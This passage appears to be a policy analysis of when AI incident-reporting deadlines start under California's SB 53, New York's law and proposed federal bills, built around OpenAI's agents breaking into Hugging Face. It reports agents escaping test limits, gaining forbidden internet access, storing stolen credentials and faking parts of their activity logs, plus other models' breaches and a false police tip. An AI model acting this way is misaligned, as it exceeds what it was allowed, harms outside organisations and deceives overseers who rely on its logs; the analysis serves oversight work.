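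On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified on 27 June.

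The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, KQED reported, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)

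On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. OpenAI concluded that its models were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

The table shows when each deadline would have fallen if the breach had been reportable and both state laws had been in force. In the table, California's deadline moves to Monday when the fifteenth day is a Sunday, but New York's deadline is not extended for weekends.

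| Starting date | What had happened | New York, 72 hours | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to agents in a hacking test | 30 June | 13 July |
| 5 July | Staff found the administrator-level break-in | 8 July | 20 July |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face began | 14 July | 27 July |
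| 13 July | The attack ended | 16 July | 28 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | 19 July | 31 July |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its models to the breach | 23 July | 4 August |

The first three dates can't start the reporting deadline for the Hugging Face breach, because the breach hadn't happened yet. They could start a separate deadline only if the agents' earlier conduct was itself reportable. They are more useful as evidence of what a careful developer would have noticed. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted an earlier response. That helps a regulator argue that OpenAI should have known sooner, but it isn't an admission that OpenAI did know.

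The dates of the attack don't show when the deadline started either. Both states count from what the developer knows, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone there had noticed the attack by 13 July.

A regulator could argue that OpenAI knew on 16 July. Hugging Face described an attacker that carried out more than 17,000 automated actions and matched the industry's forecasts of attacks by AI agents. OpenAI's staff already knew its agents had broken out of their limits before. But many people can run AI agents, and nothing public on 16 July pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI also inquired as a worried customer, which suggests that the people handling the matter didn't suspect their own models.

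That leaves 20 July as the best-supported date for actual knowledge of the breach. A reporting deadline triggered by deception may start later, because it would also depend on when OpenAI learned that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI's list of key events does not include that discovery.

### Who has checked the dates?

No outsider has published a check on what OpenAI's staff learned and when. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee independently investigated the models' behaviour, spending six days at OpenAI's offices and taking no payment from the company. According to METR (2026), they focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation.

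Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI also limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which begins a month after the internal team's observation and ends three days before Hugging Face's disclosure. These limits were reasonable for a short study of what the agents did, but they prevent the study from confirming OpenAI's account of 16 to 20 July.

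OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings. A regulator might have difficulty getting CrowdStrike's work, because OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. American law protects many communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Consultants' reports aren't always protected either. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security company's report on a data breach, although the bank argued that the report had been prepared for its lawyers.

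### Breaches that surfaced months later

Some developers learned of breaches long after they happened. An AI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. Its developer learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Suppose the access had been reportable in California and New York, with both laws in force, and the developer had reported it there on 10 September too. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline even if it had learned of the access on 31 August, because that deadline would have fallen on 3 September. In California, the report would have been on time if the developer had learned of the access on or after 26 August, and late if it had learned earlier. A regulator that knew only that the developer learned in August could therefore show a violation in New York but not in California.

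Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Up to four months passed between the first breach and the disclosure, but that doesn't show that Anthropic withheld what it knew. If it discovered the breaches on 28 July, neither deadline had passed when it went public, whereas both had passed weeks or months earlier if its staff knew in April. A regulator would need Anthropic's internal records to establish when it knew.

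OpenAI has many more dates to establish. By the end of September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). It was using some 7,000 processors to search about 50 petabytes of training and test data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The company expected the work to take months because it had to reconstruct its agents' activity month by month.

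A developer can therefore have evidence of a breach long before anyone reads it. On the most natural readings of both state laws, the reporting period starts when the developer's search finds the facts, so a slow search postpones every deadline that depends on it. To show that the search was too slow, a regulator has to show what a reasonable search would have required.

### The Midas Project's complaints

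The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Both complaints are about safety frameworks, and neither alleges a late incident report. But in the first, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether a model's capabilities had triggered a duty.

That complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classed as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

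According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that its own wording was ambiguous and required the safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and its experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

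OpenAI's reading may be what its staff always intended. But the company explained that reading in a safety report published with the model, and a law that makes a company follow its published framework does little to constrain it if it can clarify an inconvenient rule on release day. Neither side could prove whether the model had the ability, but OpenAI could act on its own answer because it decided whether to release the model. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating.

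The second complaint, in September, covered GPT-6 Astra and two earlier releases. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but none for its fourth category, harmful manipulation. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a tier for any major model since it issued the framework in May. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices fit the law. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

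This complaint is stronger than the first in one respect, because SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. If OpenAI assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier, it should probably have summarised the result. If it assigned none, it has to explain why its framework allowed that. The framework does leave some room for this, since it promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

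The Midas Project could make both complaints by comparing published documents. Outsiders can't check incident reports this way, because the reports are confidential. They can't tell whether a developer reported on time, late or not at all unless the developer or the state discloses it.

### Records and proof

To win a penalty for a late report, an attorney general would have to show that a critical safety incident occurred, that the reporting trigger was met on a particular date, and that no report arrived before the deadline. The ordinary civil standard should apply, so each point must be more likely true than not. The last point is easy to prove because the state office knows which reports it has received.

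The statutes do little to preserve evidence of what started a reporting deadline. The New York State Legislature's text and SB 53 both require a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither act requires a developer to keep its agents' logs or to record when it discovered an incident. The EU's Code of Practice is better on this point because signatories promise to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years.

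A company's own procedures can help show when it knew. Under OpenAI's framework, staff assess a potential incident, rate its severity and notify internal teams. They then analyse whether the law requires a report. Each step would normally leave a dated record, and a large developer that can't produce one will have trouble showing that it followed its framework. After the breach, OpenAI also promised rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to stop a test. Those rules should make it easier to prove when the company knew about future incidents.

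A timestamp still shows only when a machine produced an alert. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, so somebody realized something was wrong during those five and a half hours. That uncertainty is trivial for a 15-day deadline, but it is almost a quarter of the time allowed for the 24-hour warning about imminent danger.

Messages between staff are usually better evidence than alerts because they show how people interpreted the facts. If an engineer had written "these are our agents" on 18 July, OpenAI's date of knowledge would have been two days earlier. A regulator would have to find that message among millions, or hear about it from an employee.

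#### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more ways to get such records than Cal OES does. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI around 1 October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. In it, the department also asks anyone with information to come forward.

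Other authorities are seeking overlapping evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that a coalition of 15 states was seeking information from the company and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry. The preservation requests may be especially useful because they make it much harder for OpenAI to defend deleting the records later.

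In November Bonta sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He called the breach one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem.

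AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* mentions no claim about a late report under SB 53. Bonta's two claims let him argue that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate without proving when it discovered an incident, which is the hardest question about the reporting deadline. Evidence of what the company knew would still help him. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The company could have ignored a sign only if somebody there saw it, and whether anybody did could decide a case about a 15-day deadline. According to the article, Bonta also stresses that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. This supports a claim of poor monitoring, but it also supports OpenAI's position that it didn't know.

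### The fines

In both states, only the attorney general can seek a fine, and only large developers can be fined. They can be liable for failing to report an incident as required, failing to publish or submit a required document, not following their own frameworks, or making a prohibited false statement.

The maximum penalty for each violation is $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The amount depends on severity, and neither act makes each day of delay a separate violation. The maximum is therefore the same whether a report is one day or one year late, although a court should treat the two very differently.

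One disputed incident could produce several violations. A large developer that reports late, ignores the triage procedure in its framework and misleads the public about the risk could face up to $3 million in penalties in California. In New York, the total could reach $7 million if a court counts the second and third violations as "subsequent" even though they arose from the same events.

These sums are small for the companies concerned. OpenAI's search of its old data cost more in two days than California's maximum fine for one late report. A developer that cared only about the fine would have little reason to search quickly. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover for a company of OpenAI's size, is a much stronger deterrent. In the United States, a lawsuit like Bonta's may worry a developer more than the penalty for late reporting.

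### When a denial breaks the law

A developer that disputes outside findings usually says so, and the denial can violate the two states' bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk even if no reporting deadline has started to run. The bans also cover a developer's statements about how it manages that risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. They apply to private statements too, so an email to a researcher could count.

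A false statement is excused if the developer made it in good faith *and* it was reasonable under the circumstances. Sincerity alone isn't enough. In the university's case, the developer's staff ran the researchers' prompts and couldn't reproduce the dangerous help with a pathogen. How much protection the exception gives depends on what the developer then says:

- "We ran your prompts 200 times and did not get this result" is safe if it is true and the developer tested the same version of the model.
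- "We could not reproduce this result" may be misleading if staff made three attempts, or tested a version with stronger safeguards than the one the university used.
- "Our model cannot help anyone make a pathogen" is a claim about every possible prompt. If it turns out to be false, a few failed attempts won't make it reasonable.

The exception becomes harder to use once someone at the company has obtained the result. Suppose an engineer reproduces it on Wednesday, and on Thursday a press officer who doesn't know this denies the result in good faith. The developer could point to the press officer's honesty, but flatly denying a possible mass-casualty risk without asking the people who tested the model is hard to call reasonable.

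Statements about safeguards raise the same problem. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. If he brought a claim under SB 53's ban, he would have to show that this assurance was materially misleading about how OpenAI managed catastrophic risk. OpenAI could rely on the exception if the people who approved the statement reasonably believed it. That defense would be much weaker if they had already heard about the internal team's observation in May, so the attorney general would again need to know who had learned what, and when.

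A denial also proves that the developer had received and considered the claim by a certain date. To show that the denial was reasonable, the developer would probably have to produce its test results, which would show what facts it had. In California this may help the developer, because good tests that found nothing support its position that it had discovered no incident. In New York it is riskier, because records showing that the engineer had found convincing evidence of an incident could establish that the 72 hours had already started when the company denied it.

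## What changes to the trigger have been proposed, and what would they cost?

Two bills in Congress would each solve half of the problem of disputed capabilities. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would make some dangerous capabilities reportable even if they have harmed nobody, but its deadline would start only when the developer knows or reasonably believes that it has something to report. The FRONTIER Act's deadline would start once the known facts justify that belief, even if the developer doesn't hold it, but the bill covers only incidents. A developer that sincerely rejected the university's finding about the pathogen would probably face no deadline under either bill.

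| | SB 53 | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a dangerous capability reportable by itself? | No | Yes, if it could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass harm | No |
| Is the theft of weights reportable if nobody is hurt? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger | "Discovering" the incident | The developer "knows, or reasonably believes" | Facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" |
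| Deadline | 15 days | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a report 30 days late | $1 million | $60 million | $30 million |

The federal fines are higher mainly because both bills treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate one.

### The bills in Congress

Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced his bill on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists it as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. His press release, reprinted in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, gives developers seven days from "discovering dangerous activity". The bill's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), instead counts from the date the developer "knows, or reasonably believes", that reportable activity has occurred.

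That wording is better than "discovering" but weaker than New York's because, on the most natural reading, the developer itself has to hold the belief. If its staff ran the university's prompts a few times, got nothing and honestly concluded that the model couldn't help, the seven days haven't started, even if their tests were poor.

The bill would do more about capabilities that a developer has confirmed but not disclosed. If it had been in force and covered GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's report to the Commerce Department would have been due by 8 September 2026 at the latest, a week after the company designated the model's hacking ability as critical. If the deadline were counted from OpenAI's earlier "cannot rule out" statement, the report would have been due by 14 August. The phrase "has occurred" also fits capabilities badly, because no one can look up the date on which a model acquired one.

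The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, text of 22 July) copies New York's belief trigger but leaves out the determination. It keeps the four categories of critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. Under the bill, the Hugging Face breach might well have qualified as a loss of control without any argument about deception. The bill also slightly changes when the 24-hour deadline starts. The state laws count from when a developer discovers *that* an incident poses an imminent risk, whereas the bill counts from when it discovers an incident that poses one. A developer that knew about the incident but disputed the danger would therefore find it harder to argue that its 24 hours hadn't begun.

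Combining the FRONTIER Act's trigger with Moran's list of capabilities would cover the university's email. No sponsor has proposed this combination, but there may be a chance to introduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the Act's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

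Both bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so members will have to reintroduce them. Moran told Reuters that a separate reporting bill might pass more easily than a broad one, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win supermajorities in both chambers. Such a bill might need that much support, since overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives.

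### Proposals for California

In August 2026, OpenAI asked that SB 53 require monitoring for break-ins at other organisations while models are in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. The monitoring requirement would help developers learn of incidents sooner, but it would not change the word "discovering" or the 15-day deadline. It could also expand what counts as a reportable event if legislators made such break-ins reportable.

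A monitoring duty addresses delays that no change of trigger can address. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Any clock based on knowledge would have started only in late September, about two months after the tip.

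Required monitoring would also help in a dispute like the one over RubyGems, because the developer would have records of what its agents did and would break the law if it didn't monitor them. It would do little for the university, because a model that explains a step in making a pathogen hasn't broken into anything.

The proposed changes could place a considerable burden on developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its stronger safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier. Legislators could largely answer this objection by limiting the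 duty to large developers, as SB 53 already does with safety frameworks, but this would exempt small developers, whose agents can also break into companies' systems.

The summary of the Carnegie Endowment's November report on implementing SB 53 proposes no new event, trigger or deadline. In the report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues call on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Both would help when a capability is disputed, since an official who could test the university's claim wouldn't have to choose between two sets of results. Their advice may have some influence at Cal OES, where Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works.

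### Near misses and voluntary channels

Many other proposals would broaden the event that triggers reporting. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. According to Hoefer, such an action counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. If California adopted that definition, the developer in the power-station case could no longer avoid reporting by arguing that the added risk was small. But the university's result would still not count, because the model did what the researchers asked.

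The practices also cover near misses, and Hoefer reports that GovAI, a think tank, wants reporting laws to cover them too. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested an international pilot for sharing reports of failures and near misses that existing reporting duties might not cover, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Australia's government has agreed to consider compulsory reporting with set deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, but it hasn't chosen a trigger.

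The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, objects to a legal duty to report early warnings. Its May 2026 brief argued that false positives and near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, and that an overly broad mandatory trigger could discourage companies from sharing them (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). This concern has some merit, because an engineer who can warn a rival laboratory informally may hesitate if the message also starts a legal deadline. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to share information about "capabilities of concern", though the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement is used. A voluntary channel works much less well for a disputed capability, because a developer that rejects a finding does not believe it has a warning to share.

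### A reasonable-belief trigger

California could replace "discovering" with New York's belief trigger. This would help most against a developer that has read convincing evidence and refuses to accept it. Legislators would need to copy New York's reference to facts, which Moran's wording lacks.

The main objection is that developers will report almost everything, because a court may later disagree with them about what was reasonable. American banks, for example, must report a transaction if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves a crime, and financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, surveyed 19 banks and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of the reports they filed in 2017.

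Those figures overstate the danger for AI. "Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than reasonable belief, and thousands of banks handle billions of payments, while SB 53 covers perhaps a dozen companies. A report can also help an investigation even if nobody contacts the bank. A more serious weakness, as in New York, is that a developer can avoid learning the facts. Heavier fines for late reports would give developers a stronger reason to avoid learning them, unless the law also required developers to investigate.

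### A fixed period to investigate

Legislators could instead adopt the short-investigation rule with a fixed period, such as five working days. After that, the developer would be treated as knowing whatever a careful check would have found. If the university's email arrived on Monday 1 March 2027, the period would end on Monday 8 March, even if no one had opened the email.

Anyone can send an email, though, and checking claims takes a lot of time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports to the project described real vulnerabilities. About a fifth looked like worthless text written by AI. The project ended its cash rewards for reports in January 2026. A frontier developer has far more staff than curl but would also attract far more claims, including some from competitors.

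The law could keep out most worthless claims by defining a "credible" claim as one that includes certain details. A claimant might have to give the model version, the exact prompts and settings, the number of attempts and the results, and offer to answer questions. Many worthless claims would fail that test in minutes. A determined person could still fake a convincing claim, and the developer would lose a few days of an engineer's time.

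Five days is also too short to find out how dangerous a capability is, so the developer should use the period only to establish whether the result reproduces and which model produced it. Its report could leave the question of risk open. The 24-hour warning would have to stay separate, because otherwise a developer that learned of an imminent attack on the first day could claim the rest of the period to investigate.

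### A short notice marked "disputed"

A developer could also send the state a brief notice marked "disputed" soon after receiving a credible claim, then amend it as the facts became clearer. With a 72-hour deadline, the notice about the university's email would be due on Thursday 4 March, at the same time of day the email arrived. The claim itself would be the reportable event, as it already is in California when a hospital patient alleges an assault. The developer wouldn't have to agree that the capability exists, and nobody would have to decide whether a capability can be an incident.

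This change would also produce the most paperwork. In the earlier example, a developer received 200 allegations a year, of which 22 looked credible. Ten such developers would send 220 notices a year. If an official spent half a day reading each one, that would take 110 working days, or about half of one person's year. Even an office as new as DIGIT could manage that, but this covers only reading the notices, and testing a single claim properly could take weeks.

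Most notices would probably require no action. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office received about 14,000 reports of data breaches in the first year of the GDPR, up from about 3,300 the year before. It closed more than 12,000 of them that year, of which about 17.5% required the organisation to take action and fewer than 0.5% led to an improvement plan or a fine. Breaches had not necessarily quadrupled, since a rising count can reflect better reporting, better detection or wider use as easily as more failures, as Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. The state could limit the work by letting officials choose which disputed notices to review, as they already can with reports from the public.

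Biologists and security researchers worry more about leaks than about paperwork. A government file of prompts that make models explain nerve agents would be an obvious target. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, used for chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data, but it couldn't rule out that they had seen some. The notice should therefore leave out the prompts and the answers. It could give the date of the claim, the model, the general kind of danger and the developer's position, while the developer kept the rest for officials to inspect. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a thief could still learn from the notice which models were worth attacking.

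#### Can a notice become an admission?

Hoefer warns that a candid incident report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers will therefore want to write as little as possible. Moran's bill would address this by keeping reports, and material created solely to prepare them, out of evidence in civil, criminal and administrative cases against the developer. Governments also couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still use it to prevent harm, and anyone could sue on evidence obtained independently.

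This protection is probably too broad. If an attorney general first learned from a notice that a developer had misled the public about a model's safeguards, Moran's bill would require her to prove that her case rested on other evidence, and the developer would contest every document she found afterwards. Under a narrower rule, a notice wouldn't count as an admission that the claim is true, but the developer's ordinary records would stay open to investigators. That would suit a disputed notice well, because the developer has already stated its disagreement there.

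Another option is to send notices to an agency that doesn't punish anyone. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons with the aviation regulator. Wei and Heim compare regulatory and non-regulatory recipients for AI reports in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026). But there are so few frontier developers that removing the company's name would seldom hide which one had reported.

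### A log of outside claims

The least burdensome change would require developers to record every outside claim, including the date it arrived, the model it concerned, who examined it and what they found. Many developers presumably keep similar records already. These records would establish when a dispute began, without starting a deadline or flooding officials with reports.

Missing dates are a problem in older reporting systems. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined more than four million reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, nearly 14% arrived late, and roughly 15% couldn't be classified because their dates were missing or invalid.

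Such a log would still be useful alongside automatic monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of those people would have been the companies' own staff, so the figure doesn't measure what outsiders contribute, but it suggests that a developer relying only on automated alerts would miss many incidents.

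If the log stays on the developer's own servers, a regulator would see it only after something had gone wrong, and perhaps only with a subpoena. Staff who expected a regulator to read the log might also record less, or steer researchers towards phone calls. Legislators could require large developers to include the number of open claims in the quarterly risk summaries they already send, and give the state office power to inspect the log. Moran's bill goes some way towards this by requiring developers to state in each report when they discovered the information, and by allowing the Commerce Department to inspect their records.

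A record of the date kept outside the developer's control would be better still. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, describes a voluntary federal programme for reporting AI flaws, with a national database. If researchers filed a claim there on the day they emailed the developer, the log would be difficult to backdate, though the filing wouldn't prove that anyone at the company had read the email.

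Logging works best alongside the disputed notice. A developer could record all 200 allegations in the earlier example and notify the state of the 22 that looked credible. An inspector could later check whether the developer had sorted them honestly. This would take much less work than filing 200 notices. The developer would still make the first judgement of credibility, but there would be a dated record of every claim it set aside.
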